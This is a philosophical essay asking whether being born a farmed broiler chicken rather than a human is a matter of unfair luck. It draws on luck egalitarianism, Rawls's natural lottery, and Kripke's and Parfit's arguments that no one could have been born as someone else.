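# The unfairness of being born into one's circumstances: luck, identity and the farmed animal

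## What the complaint says and the ideas it uses

Some people who think about farmed animals feel that the gap between an animal's life and their own is unfair, because neither of them did anything to earn the life they have. The luck argument starts with this reasoning and concludes from the unfairness that a person should care about the animal's interests as much as their own. The complaint draws on two debates that philosophers have mostly held separately and about human beings. Political philosophers ask whether it is unjust that some people are born poor or sick, while metaphysicians ask whether anyone could have been somebody else and what that would mean.

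### A reader and a chicken

British farmers send most broilers, the chickens they raise for meat, to slaughter at about 35 days old, according to *Chicken farming in the UK*, a guide by the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. Chickens can live for five to ten years. A healthy reader of 35 has already lived a year for each of the broiler's days. A typical broiler gains around 62 grams a day because breeders have selected her strain to grow as big and as fast as possible on as little feed as possible. This rapid growth makes leg and heart problems much more likely. She shares a building with some 25,000 others, on wood shavings that the farmer generally does not replace until the flock leaves. The dim light encourages the birds to eat and discourages them from moving. Britain slaughtered 1.1 billion broilers in 2025.

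*Stakeholder views on shifting UK chicken meat production to slower-growing broilers* (2025), a study from the Royal Veterinary College, cites recent research in which between 5.4% and 24.6% of broilers walked badly enough that they were probably in pain. Crowding is a more general problem. EFSA's *PLS* on broilers, a plain-language summary from the European Union's food safety agency, reports that current stocking densities impair the birds' welfare. A laying hen in a conventional cage would be an equally good example for the argument. She lives for about 60 to 80 weeks, and Welfare Footprint, a project that estimates how long farmed animals spend in pain, puts her space at 430 to 450 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper.

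In steps, the reader's complaint about the broiler goes like this:

1. Her life is far worse than mine.
2. Neither of us did anything to get the place we have.
3. So it is a matter of luck that I got my life and she got hers.
4. I could have been her.
5. It is unfair when one creature is worse off than another through luck.
6. So I should weigh her interests as my own.

Step 4, the exchange claim, is about what was really possible, so being able to imagine the exchange is not enough to make it true. The conclusion, step 6, is a demand for impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. This does not mean treating everyone the same way, because a chicken lacks some interests that people have, such as an interest in a pension.

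The closest human parallel concerns birthplace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives the example of affluent people who reflect on the poor in poor countries. Many would be inclined to think that being born there is simply bad luck, that they do not deserve their own better start, and that this makes the inequality unjust. The luck argument applies the same thought to other species.

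### Four questions in one

A reader who asks "Why is she in that shed and not me?" may want to know any of four things.

One question is what caused such lives to exist, and it can be answered without mentioning fairness. The causes are the demand for cheap meat and the work of breeders, whose three main strains now dominate the world market. A fuller answer would include the particular egg and hatchery and, for the reader, how their parents met.

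Someone who knew all the causes involved might still ask why they are not the one living the bird's life. Some philosophers think this question is about a real fact that the causes leave out. Others think that once we have explained why the bird exists and why the reader exists, nothing is left to explain, because the reader could never have been the bird.

Whether the difference is unfair is a separate question from what anyone has reason to do about it. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) describes a view on which it is bad that Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now, but someone who accepts that view can do nothing for the Incas. And a reader with no opinion about fairness could still think there is a strong reason to help the bird, simply because her legs hurt.

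### Bad, unfair, unjust and wrong

It is easy to slide between these four words, and a good deal depends on not doing so.

If an epidemic leaves everyone in a village equally ill, that is bad but not unfair, at least among the villagers, because nobody is worse off than anybody else. Parfit notes that a concern for equality cannot explain why it is worse for everyone to be equally badly off than equally well off.

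Suppose that one of two twins is born blind. Many people would call this unfair to the blind twin, even after learning that no one caused it. Parfit tests whether a person objects to inequality itself by imagining a world divided into two halves that do not know of each other. In one version, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200. In another, everyone is at 140. The unequal version has the higher average, 150. Someone who still thinks it worse because of the inequality cannot blame envy or domination, since the two groups never meet. They must think that inequality is in itself bad or unfair, which Parfit calls the telic view.

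Injustice, as Parfit uses the word, always involves wrongdoing. For example, an official acts unjustly if she distributes public grain and gives none to the families she dislikes. The objection is to how the shares became unequal, and she is responsible for that. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice, which describes justice as a matter of claims that people can rightfully make against whoever dispenses it. Parfit calls a view deontic if it holds that inequality matters only when it results from wrongdoing.

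Wrongness is a property of acts, and an act can be wrong without being unfair. A farmer who carelessly lets a whole flock go thirsty does wrong, even though he treats all the birds alike.

One of Parfit's examples separates the unfair from the unjust. Some people are about to hand out resources in equal shares when a gust of wind scatters everything unequally. If they planned equal shares only to avoid favouritism, they may have no reason to redistribute the resources, because no one showed favouritism. But if they think the inequality itself is bad, they do have a reason, and anyone who opposes redistribution has to give a reason against it.

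This report keeps "unjust" for cases with a wrongdoer and "unfair" for the complaint about luck, though many writers call an inequality unjust when it comes from bad luck alone, as in the birthplace example. The distinction helps with the broiler because the two complaints are easily confused in her case. Nobody arranged that she, and not the reader, should be a chicken, but people did choose her breed, her shed and the day of her slaughter. Those choices could be unjust even if the luck argument failed.

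### What it would take to have been her

Philosophers use the term "numerical identity" for being one and the same individual, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two chicks from one hatchery tray may look exactly alike, but they are different birds, since one can die while the other goes on eating. A chick that hatched on day one is the same bird as the 2.2-kilogram chicken it has become by day 35, even though it looks very different. The exchange claim is about identity in this sense. The reader is claiming that this very person might have been that very bird, not just that a person might have lived in a shed or had a mind like a chicken's.

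Philosophers usually explain "might have been" using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A reader who is a dentist in the actual world might be a baker in another. Something is possible if it is true in at least one world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. An essential property is one that an individual could not have existed without, so the individual has it in every world where they exist. Being a dentist is clearly not essential to the reader, but being human might be, and so might having come from a particular sperm and egg. If either is essential to her, there is no world in which she is a chicken.

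The birthplace example requires much less. The affluent person's parents might have moved to a poorer country before the birth, and the same child would then have been born there.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* describes a case in which a fact seems lucky even though it could not have been otherwise. Jack the Ripper is terrorizing the neighbourhood, and someone hears a knock at the door. The visitor is only their friend Bob, and they may well feel lucky that Bob is not the Ripper. Yet if the Ripper is some other man, Bob could not have been him. At most, Bob could have committed the same kind of murders. The philosopher Steven Hales, who credits the example to John Hawthorne, uses it against theories on which a lucky fact must be one that could easily have been otherwise. If Hales is right, a person might be lucky not to be someone they could never have been.

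### What makes something a matter of luck

In ordinary talk, an event is luck for someone when it matters to them, happens by chance and is outside their control. Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions are needed and how to state them.

Almost everyone agrees that an event is lucky or unlucky for an individual only if it matters to that individual. Nobody is unlucky when atomic nuclei join and explode at the other end of the galaxy. A dog can be lucky to survive a rockfall, but a stick can't, because nothing is good or bad for a stick. Duncan Pritchard once held that an event is lucky for an individual only if they would consider it significant if they knew the relevant facts. E. J. Coffman objected that this rules out sentient animals, and Nathan Ballantyne objected that it rules out newborn babies. Ballantyne instead requires only that the event be good or bad for some interest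 the individual has, and a broiler chicken with painful legs can meet that condition.

For chance there is a simple formula by Nicholas Rescher, in which S is the value of the event to the person and Prob[E] is the probability that it would happen:

Luck = S × (1 − Prob[E])

If a prize of £100 has a value of 100, winning it at odds of one in a thousand scores 99.9 for luck, and winning it on the toss of a coin scores 50. Other philosophers explain luck in terms of possible worlds. A lottery winner is lucky because she loses in most of the worlds very close to the actual one, where a ball or two falls differently. But a lottery involves one person who faces several outcomes. If the exchange claim were true, there would similarly be one individual who might have got either the reader's life or the bird's.

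No one controls their own birth, but lack of control may not be enough by itself to make something a matter of luck. Nobody controls the sunrise, and it matters a great deal to everyone, but few would call it luck. Pritchard and Rescher prefer the word "fortune" for good things that come to people in the natural course of events, with little chance involved. On this usage, a person is fortunate to have good health and lucky to win a raffle. Critics answer that English speakers use the two words interchangeably, and it is hard to believe that they are all mistaken.

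Writers on justice often use "luck" in a weaker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one definition on which something is a matter of luck for someone if they are not morally responsible for it, and another on which it is a matter of luck if they do not deserve it. Neither definition mentions chance. So a reader who says that it is luck who got which life may mean only that neither of them earned it, which adds little to step 2. If the reader means that the lives could have been swapped, they also need the exchange claim.

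### Where people leave the argument

Almost everyone in this literature accepts that neither the reader nor the bird did anything to get their place. Some doctrines of rebirth deny this, because they make a creature's present form depend on its conduct in an earlier life. Writers disagree more about how much better off the reader is than the bird. Those who deny that being an animal is a misfortune can accept that the bird's pain is bad for her, but add that she loses nothing by never reading a novel. On their view, the reader is better off than the bird, but by less than it seems to the reader.

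Origin essentialists reject the exchange claim. They hold that an individual could not have come from a different sperm and egg, so the reader could not have hatched as a bird. If luck needs a real alternative, they must also reject the claim that it was luck who got which life, though they can keep that claim in the thin sense. Their opponents think there is a further fact about which creature one is. Some of them appeal to a haecceity, a supposed property of being this very individual, beyond all its qualities.

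Luck egalitarians accept a version of step 5, usually restricted to people: it is unjust for some to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Many others oppose it, for different reasons. Robert Nozick held that people can be entitled to what luck has given them. Relational egalitarians think equality is about how individuals stand to and treat one another, not about natural differences in fortune. John Rawls called the natural distribution of talents "neither just nor unjust", although Parfit suspects that Rawls did think it bad. Parfit also points to a gap in the reasoning. An advantage is morally arbitrary if nothing its owner did or deserves supports it. Such an advantage is not justified, and its owner has no principled objection to giving it up, but it does not follow that the inequality is unjustified and that someone ought to correct it. Another doubt, specific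 to farming, is what philosophers call the non-identity problem: without the farm this bird would never have existed, so it is hard to say how the farm has made her worse off.

Some people accept every step of the argument up to and including the unfairness, but reject the conclusion that the bird's interests count equally, because they think a person may give extra weight to their own life or their own kind. Utilitarians accept that conclusion for a different reason, which is that equal interests matter equally, so they don't need to settle whether the reader could have been the bird.

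## The case that one's place in the world is a matter of luck

### Rawls and the natural lottery

The best-known argument that nobody earns their starting point is about differences in family and talent. John Rawls (1999) reaches it in *A Theory of Justice* by comparing ways of running an economy, each of which removes one more influence of luck. He begins with a society in which the law bars nobody from any job and the best applicant gets it. A surgeon's daughter will probably still do better than a cleaner's daughter, because she went to a better school and grew up expecting to do well. Rawls thinks it is obviously unjust to let people's shares depend on things "so arbitrary from a moral point of view".

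Suppose the society then fixes its schools, so that two children with the same ability and drive have the same prospects whatever their parents' jobs. Incomes now depend on talent. But the children did no more to get their talents than to get their parents, and Rawls sees no better reason to let this "natural lottery" determine incomes than to let class determine them. Anyone bothered by one of these influences should, on reflection, be bothered by the other.

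Rawls argues that even the willingness to work hard depends on a happy family and good social circumstances. He concludes that nobody deserves their greater natural abilities or their better starting place in society.

The luck argument also extends to species. Someone who no longer accepts class and talent as grounds for a better life has to explain why species is different. The reader did nothing to become human, and being human has affected their prospects far more than their parents' income did. Rawls did not extend the argument this far. He was choosing rules for people who produce things together and have to divide the proceeds. Chickens are among the goods being divided, but they are not parties to that arrangement.

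### How far luck reaches

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) started from the natural idea that we cannot judge people morally for what they do not control, and then described four ways in which luck affects what we praise and blame them for.

Luck affects how things turn out. Two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked, and a child runs in front of one of them. That driver kills the child, and he will blame himself far more than the other does. Luck also affects the circumstances people face. Had the Nazis never taken power, a man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived quietly and harmed nobody. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. An envious man may congratulate his rivals warmly and never harm them, yet people think less of him for a feeling he cannot help. Finally, luck affects how earlier causes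 determine what a person does, which is the problem of free will.

Each of these takes away something a person might get credit for. Without the results, only the choice is left. But the choice depended on the person's circumstances and character, and even the act of will itself had causes that began before the person was born. Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". He thought the problem had, in a sense, no solution, because we cannot see ourselves as mere events, and he did not say that we should stop blaming people.

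Constitutive luck matters most for the comparison with the broiler. If a person's temperament is luck, then presumably so is having a human brain, though some philosophers think the whole idea is confused because nobody existed beforehand to be lucky. The bird is not to blame for her situation, and showing this doesn't require the regress. The regress matters for readers who might say they earned at least part of their good life by studying and working. If Nagel is right, the studying came from a temperament and an upbringing they did not choose.

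Critics say that this proves too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the regress as the principle that if the causes of something are a matter of luck for a person, so is the thing itself. The causes of a man's reckless driving go back to before he was born, so on this principle his recklessness is his own bad luck. Several philosophers, including Robert Nozick, treat this as a reason to reject the principle. Many compatibilists, who think responsibility can exist even if everything has a prior cause, hold that a person is responsible for acts that come from deliberation sensitive to reasons. Nagel replies that when we think about new cases, we find that the lack of control matters there too, so the demand for control was not invented to fit a few clear cases. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, explains that a person could fully meet this demand, and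 be responsible in a way free of all luck, only by creating herself out of nothing.

The luck argument doesn't depend on this dispute over free will. Even if the compatibilists are right and the reader deserves full credit for their career, the reader did nothing to be born a human rather than a chicken, and most of the difference between the two lives comes from that.

### From luck to a principle of justice

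Knight (2012), in *Distributive Luck*, distinguishes luck in one's share of good things from luck in how much blame one gets. Someone who jumps into a dangerous river to save a child earns praise, but most people do not think justice requires society to pay him. The distinction is useful here because a chicken can be worse off than others through no doing of her own, even though nobody praises or blames her.

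Luck egalitarians argue that inequalities due to luck are unjust. Richard Arneson argued in 1989 that it is bad, other things equal, when some people do worse than others through no choice or fault of their own. G. A. Cohen wrote in the same year that egalitarians should aim to eliminate "involuntary disadvantage", and that genuine choice excuses inequalities that would otherwise be unacceptable.

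In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, four people differ in talent and effort, and there are 80 units of reward to share out among them. For simplicity, talent is assumed to be entirely a matter of luck and effort not at all.

| Person | Effort | Talent | Actual reward | Reward after removing the effect of luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | Low | 10 | 17.5 |
| Dorothy | Low | High | 20 | 17.5 |
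| Claude | High | Low | 20 | 22.5 |
| Beatrice | High | High | 30 | 22.5 |

Adam gains because his low talent no longer counts against him, but he still receives less than Claude, who tried harder. The case is more complicated if Adam would have tried harder had he been more talented, which is Rawls's worry about effort. If the broiler were added as a fifth row, with welfare in place of reward, her effort column would be blank because she cannot decide to apply herself or to slack off, and all of her disadvantage would count as luck.

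If being born a broiler chicken is a matter of luck, it is the kind of luck that egalitarians object to most. Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which comes from a gamble that a person could have declined, such as buying a lottery ticket, from brute luck, which comes from a risk that the person did not choose to take, such as going blind from a genetic condition. Many luck egalitarians accept inequalities that come from option luck, but the broiler's would be brute luck, because it had no choice about the circumstances it was born into.

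Arneson and Cohen wrote about people. Larry Temkin's formula, which *The Luck Egalitarianism of G.A. Cohen* by Albertsen quotes, is wider. It concerns what it is "for some to be worse off than others", and Temkin does not specify what kind of beings "some" refers to. More importantly, all three versions rest on the reason that the individual did nothing to bring about her disadvantage, which is at least as true of a chicken as of a person.

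Egalitarian concern about luck already covers individuals who are not yet rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines the luck that matters to justice partly in terms of an individual's capacities as a rational agent, but a child born with a serious genetic disease is a standard example of unjust bad luck, and a newborn is not yet a rational agent. Peter Vallentyne, who thinks justice requires equal initial prospects, suggests comparing people's prospects at about the time they become sentient, long before they can reason. Chickens are sentient too, so an egalitarian who excludes them needs a further premise, such as the relational egalitarian's view that equality is about how members of a society treat one another.

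### From "undeserved" to "unfair"

"Undeserved" has two meanings, and mixing them up weakens the argument. An innocent man's prison sentence is undeserved because he deserves to be free. A healthy woman's two working kidneys are undeserved only in the sense that they have nothing to do with what she deserves. Being human is undeserved in this second sense, and that alone is not an objection to it.

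Rawls held that the distribution of talents is a natural fact, and that institutions are just or unjust in how they deal with it. A caste society is unjust because it bases a system of ranks on accidents of birth. Rawls did discuss a "principle of redress", the idea that society should somehow make up for undeserved inequalities, but he thought it plausible only as one consideration to weigh against others, such as raising the average standard of life.

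The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes two arguments from luck to equality, a distinction it takes from Nozick. The "positive" argument is that people are not responsible for the advantages they get from birth and talent, that it is wrong for them to have advantages over others that they are not responsible for, and that justice therefore requires a more equal distribution. The problem is that the second premise already counts undeserved differences as wrong, but not undeserved sameness, so anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt the premise too.

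The "negative" argument starts by presuming that people should be equally well off. If someone objects that the better-off have earned what they have, the egalitarian replies that they did not earn the talents and upbringing that made this possible. This argument is more modest and harder to resist, but it does not close the gap that Parfit pointed out, because it depends on a prior commitment to equality.

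If someone has never thought that humans and chickens should be equally well off, learning that neither earned their place in the world will not change their mind.

### Hurley's objection and Cohen's reply

Susan Hurley made this into a general objection to luck egalitarianism, arguing that "Equalities can be just as much a matter of luck as inequalities" (quoted in The Mises Review's *The Politics of Good Fortune*, 2003). For example, two people are stranded on separate islands. One island happens to be lush and the other barren, so one castaway lives much better than the other. Then a powerful egalitarian dumps a shipload of fertiliser on the barren island, and the two become equally well off. Neither castaway controlled the arrival of the fertiliser, so their equality is just as much a matter of luck for them as their inequality was.

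She concludes that the aim of neutralizing luck can neither justify equality nor specify what it requires. Lang (2015), in *How Interesting is the “Boring Problem” for Luck Egalitarianism?*, explains the dilemma behind this. When we say that the castaway on the barren island has bad luck, we may mean that he is worse off than the other castaway through factors beyond his control. Removing bad luck then means removing the gap between them, but only because we defined bad luck in terms of that gap. Or we may mean that he is worse off than he might have been. Then we have no particular reason to expect that correcting everyone's luck would leave them equal, and often there is no fact about what someone would have had without luck. This second difficulty is worse in the broiler's case, because taking away everything in her life that she did not control would leave no life to compare with her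 actual one.

Lang's own concern is a puzzle that Hurley thought boring. Ernest's choices earn him X and Bertie's earn him X + Y. Neither controls what the other does, so neither is responsible for the gap of Y. The same is true of practically every gap between two individuals, so a reader who says "neither of us is responsible for the gap between us" has said very little. Hurley suggests that the gap does not matter as long as each person is responsible for their own level, a solution Lang finds incomplete. This solution would not help the reader dismiss the broiler's case, because she is not responsible for her own level.

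Cohen agreed that neutralizing luck does not justify egalitarianism, but he did not see this as a problem for the view. Nobody can defend utilitarianism by pointing out that it promotes utility, because that is what utilitarianism is. Opposition to luck is likewise "too definitive of the position" to serve as an argument for it. On his view, egalitarians object to unfairness, and equal shares can be unfair too. Knight gives an example from Will Kymlicka in which two people start with the same talents and resources, and one works hard at gardening while the other plays tennis all day. Taxing the gardener to make them equal would ignore their different choices.

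The islands example also has a simple answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests reading "neutralizing luck" as shorthand for removing the difference that luck makes between people. Affirmative action, for example, can remove the difference that past discrimination against women makes to who gets into a university, even though it does not erase the discrimination itself. Likewise, the fertiliser removes the difference that luck makes between the castaways.

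These replies preserve luck egalitarianism but limit the role of luck. People who already object to inequality can use it to decide which inequalities to object to. In a symposium by Hurley and Arneson, Arneson agreed that it would be a fallacy to infer equal shares directly from unchosen bad luck. Lippert-Rasmussen (2005) defends a larger role for luck, arguing that the aim of neutralizing bad luck, as opposed to luck in general, may be able to support equality without assuming it. If he is wrong, the luck argument has to rely on a direct judgment that it is unfair for one creature to be worse off through no doing of her own. Many people make that judgment about the blind twin.

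### What if there had been a fair draw?

Another problem with talk of a natural lottery is that ordinary lotteries are a way of being fair. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equally strong claims to it. A doctor who tosses a coin is fairer than one who picks the patient she likes. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, giving each an equal chance comes closest to doing that.

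Suppose a fair draw had assigned every life before anyone was born or hatched, with everyone having the same chance of each. If the reader drew a good life and the broiler a bad one, neither could complain about the procedure. So if the original complaint was that lives were assigned in a biased way, a fair draw would remove it entirely. Since no draw took place, there was no biased draw either.

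This would not satisfy most people who feel the complaint, and Brian Barry's example of a caste society helps explain why. The society assigns babies to castes by a fair lottery, so everyone starts with the same opportunity, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that the lottery reduces the injustice at all. A lottery is a good way to allocate something scarce, such as a single kidney, because somebody has to go without. But a society doesn't have to have a bottom caste, and a lottery doesn't excuse creating a terrible position and then filling it at random. Similarly, if farmers assigned places in their sheds by a fair draw, we could still ask them to justify the conditions inside.

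It also matters that nobody, human or chicken, agreed to take a chance on the circumstances of their birth. People who buy raffle tickets, by contrast, accept that they may lose, so an egalitarian can think that the state has no business undoing the result.

Someone who thinks of birth as a lottery can therefore still make two complaints. One is that some lives are so bad, or that lives are so unequal. The other is that nothing justifies this particular creature getting the worse life.

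### Swapping places

Leaving aside whether an exchange is possible, suppose that the reader and the broiler had each had the other's life from the start, and that the human life is worth 100 and the broiler's 5. These numbers are made up, but the size of the gap does not affect the point.

| Arrangement | The one who is actually the reader | The one who is actually the broiler | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
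| As things are | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Swapped | 5 | 100 | 95 |

Swapping the lives of the reader and the broiler would change who has grounds for complaint, but it would not remove any unfairness. There would still be one good life and one bad one, and nobody would have done anything to earn either. If the actual arrangement is unfair to the broiler, the swapped one is unfair to the reader for the same reason and to the same degree.

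A swap can make things fairer by returning something to the person with a claim to it, as when a thief gives back a stolen bicycle, or by dividing a burden equally, as when two nurses take turns on the night shift. Swapping the reader and the broiler chicken would do neither. The chicken had no earlier claim to a human life that the reader then took from her, and the two of them will not trade places halfway through their lives.

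A reader might still be very glad not to be in the shed, and that gladness may be why they think about the bird at all. But if the unfairness is the same whichever of them is in the shed, it does not depend on the idea that the reader could have been there. An egalitarian who objects to the gap between the two lives can give up the exchange claim without weakening the objection. Someone who objects to who got which life has a harder case to make, because they must explain why it would have been better if the lives had been swapped.

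### Arbitrary without a draw

A decision can be arbitrary without being left to chance. A landlord who turns away everyone whose surname begins with M is acting arbitrarily, because he has no reason he could give them. Rawls puts this sort of arbitrariness at the centre of the concept of justice. In a passage included in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), he writes that people who disagree about justice can still agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties.

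This suggests a version of the complaint that does not involve a lottery, in which an inequality is arbitrary when no reason justifies it to whoever is worse off. This version does not rely on the veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles without knowing who one is. The textbook chapter *John Rawls* points out that the argument from moral arbitrariness can be made without it. Asking whether an inequality can be justified in this way also differs from asking whether people deserve their advantages. A doctor may not deserve her talent for medicine, but there may still be a good reason, even from a hospital porter's point of view, to pay her more than him.

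Rawls's difference principle describes what such a reason could be. People whom nature has favoured may gain "only on terms that improve the situation of those who have lost out". If higher pay brings in doctors who will treat the porter when he is ill, he has a reason to accept it. Breeders made the broiler grow fast, and farmers keep her in a crowded shed, because this makes chicken cheap. The benefit goes to people who were already much better off than she is, and she is harmed. Rawls was not writing about chickens, but it is hard to think of a clearer example of the policies he objected to, those that "favor the more fortunate twice over".

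Like a baby, a farmed animal cannot understand reasons, but we can ask which reasons a guardian who cared only about her would accept on her behalf. Cheap meat would not be one of them. The only reason the guardian might accept is that the animal would not have existed without the farm.

The no-draw version is less convincing about differences that nobody arranged. There may be no reason that justifies to a chicken her inability to read, or to a rabbit its being slower than the fox, but that is an objection only if these differences need justifying. People who regard equality as the default will say that they do, while Rawls, who called such things natural facts, would not. We don't have to settle this for the shed, because people chose it, and anyone who gives the chicken's interests any weight can ask them for a reason.

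## The objection that no one could have been born as someone else

As most people would put it, the luck argument includes the exchange claim, which is that I could have been that broiler chicken. Many metaphysicians think this is false for reasons that also apply between humans, so they think the reader could not have been the child next door either.

In Cormac McCarthy's novel *All the Pretty Horses*, in a passage Robertson quotes at the start of *Essentialism*, two cowboys argue about whether one of them could have been born to a different mother. He says that he would have been born in Alabama if his father had not run away from home at fifteen. "You wouldn't of been born at all," his friend tells him, because his mother came from San Angelo and his father would never have met her. The first cowboy answers that his father would have met somebody, so he would have been born somewhere.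 A reader who says "I could have been that bird" likewise assumes that they would have existed in any case, and wonders only where and as what.

### Kripke on the Queen's parents

The best-known case against the first cowboy comes from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1972), a set of lectures from 1970. Kripke asks whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman. In one sense she could, because a newspaper could announce tomorrow that she was without contradicting itself. But that concerns what people might find out. Kripke supposes that we already know who her parents were, and asks whether this very woman could have come from the Trumans.

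To work out what might have happened to something, Kripke takes the actual history of the world up to some moment and lets it go differently from there. If history changes after Queen Elizabeth's birth, she might become a pauper, or someone might swap her with another baby. If it changes before her conception, the Trumans might have a daughter who looks just like her and even becomes Queen of England. Kripke thinks this daughter would be a different woman, and that Elizabeth might never have existed. He concludes that "anything coming from a different origin would not be this object". By a person's origin he means the particular sperm and egg, so who carries the pregnancy doesn't matter. This view is called origin essentialism, and Kripke admits that many people won't be convinced by it, at least at first.

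He also discusses an example from Timothy Sprigge that is closer to the broiler case. Sprigge asked whether we can really conceive of the Queen's having always been a swan. The word "always" is there because a witch might turn her into a swan tomorrow, which would not show that she could have hatched from an egg. The exchange claim is about being the broiler from the start, so stories about people who turn into animals do not support it.

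In a footnote, Kripke sketches something closer to a proof, this time about tables:

1. A carpenter made table B from one block of wood. Suppose she had also made a second table, D, from a different block.
2. B and D would then be two different tables.
3. If two things are distinct, they are distinct in every possible world. If both were identical to some one thing in another world, they would be identical to each other.
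4. So if the carpenter had used only the second block and made D, the table in front of her would still not have been B.
5. B could not have come from the second block.

The third step alone refutes the exchange claim in its literal form. The reader and the broiler both exist and are distinct individuals. If distinct individuals are distinct in every possible world, then the reader is not that bird in any possible world.

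A reader might make the weaker claim that they could have been some chicken or other, perhaps one that never hatched. The third step does not exclude this, because there is no actual bird for the reader to be distinct from. But origin essentialism does, because every chicken comes from the egg and sperm of chickens, and the reader came from the egg and sperm of two people.

### Doubts about the proof

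The table argument has a gap between its first step and its fourth, because it assumes that whatever table the carpenter made from the second block would have been D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Origin Essentialism* describes Nathan Salmon's attempts to state this assumption in a form that is true. One block of wood could become a pedestal table or a folding table, and these would be different tables, so Salmon adds that the design must be the same. But suppose that over the years the owner of a table replaces every piece of it, and someone then collects the discarded wood and builds a table to the original design. The same wood and the same design have now produced two tables. Salmon and Graeme Forbes answer, roughly, that the second table could not have existed without the first. According to the encyclopedia, this probably doesn't help much, because the answer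 is less intuitive than the conclusion it is meant to protect. Robertson (1998), in *Possibilities and the Arguments for Origin Essentialism*, finds both philosophers' arguments inadequate.

One of the difficulties could seem to save the exchange claim from the objection. Most origin essentialists accept that a table could have had a slightly different origin, with one molecule swapped for another. But if the table had been like that, it could have differed by one more molecule, and so on until none of the original wood was left. Someone could apply the same reasoning to the reader's fertilised egg, changing one molecule at a time until it was a chicken's. It would then seem that the reader could have been a chicken.

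Salmon avoids this conclusion by denying that whatever is possibly possible is possible, which means giving up the standard logic of possibility. Forbes treats the puzzle like the old one about how many grains of sand make a heap. Both solutions have drawbacks, but nobody concludes from the heap puzzle that one grain is a heap, and this puzzle is an equally poor reason to think that a person could have been a chicken.

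Some philosophers reject origin essentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties*, Penelope Mackie defends roughly the view that a thing's only essential properties are trivial ones, such as being identical to itself. Someone who agrees with her can say that the reader might have been a chicken, but would still need to answer the point about distinctness before saying that the reader might have been this particular chicken.

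### What would in fact have happened

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, makes a weaker claim that is much harder to deny. He quotes a woman who finds it fascinating to speculate about who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and says she has overlooked the answer "No one".

Parfit's reasoning is mostly biological. Each person grew from one ovum and one sperm out of millions. If a couple had conceived even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have reached the ovum. Philosophers may disagree about whether a child from the same ovum and a different sperm would have been the same person. Parfit avoids this dispute by claiming that anyone whose parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual time would in fact never have existed, since the ovum would have been different too. Parfit wrote about people, but chickens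 also grow from one ovum and one sperm. A hen in lay releases a new ovum most days, so for her chicks the equivalent period would be about a day.

Parfit says that this is "in fact true", not that it is necessarily true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* illustrate the difference. If Ed had not lit a cigarette, the house would not have burned down, but it could have burned down in some other way. Similarly, Parfit's claim leaves open a remote possibility that the reader could have come from other cells.

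The exchange claim may survive as a bare possibility, but one too remote to be of much use to someone who feels lucky not to be the broiler. A lottery winner could easily have lost, but if Parfit is right, no small change would have put the reader in the shed as a chicken. Had the reader's parents never met, the world would have had one person fewer, or a different person, and the bird would have been the same bird. Parfit asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

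### Whether being oneself can be luck

Someone could accept all this and still call it luck that they are who they are. Nicholas Rescher argued that this makes no sense, because there has to be a person for luck to happen to. As he put it, "identity must precede luck". *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* explains this using possible worlds. If a fact is luck for someone only when it could easily have been otherwise, then nobody's essential properties are luck for them, because a person does not exist in any world where they lack those properties.

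Rescher's formula, which multiplies an outcome's value by one minus its probability, gives the same result. Suppose that being human is worth 100 to the reader. If the reader could only ever have been human, their probability of being human, given that they exist, is 1. Their luck is therefore 100 × (1 − 1) = 0.

This leaves plenty of room for luck in how people turn out. Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe were identical twins, born in Trinidad in 1933, whose parents separated soon afterwards. Stöhr's mother took him to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Yufe stayed with their father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli navy. Their parents could have divided the boys the other way, and each twin would still have existed and might have lived much as his brother did. Rescher could therefore agree that Yufe was lucky. The reader and the broiler differ from the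 twins because no parents' decision could have given either of them the other's birth.

Susan Hurley objects to the picture of a natural lottery, and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen explains the problem with it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutive Luck*. A woman who wins a raffle would still have existed if she had lost. But a lottery for essential properties would need players who exist before they have any such properties, as bare selves with no species and no parents. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that this looks incoherent. Someone who believes that souls exist before bodies would say that there are such players, but Rawls certainly did not mean to rely on souls.

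Dan-Cohen (2008), in *Luck and Identity*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering regret. He uses Bernard Williams's example of the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family to paint in Tahiti. Dan-Cohen thinks that some projects come to define who a person is, as painting defined Gauguin. If Gauguin in old age wished that he had stayed in France and become a bank teller, he would be wishing for a world with a bank teller in it and no Gauguin. Taken seriously, the wish to have been someone else is incoherent, because it is a wish to be both oneself and not oneself. Dan-Cohen responds to the idea that it might be luck to be who one is by asking "who else could one be?", since an event can be good or bad luck for a subject only if the same subject exists both with the event and without it.

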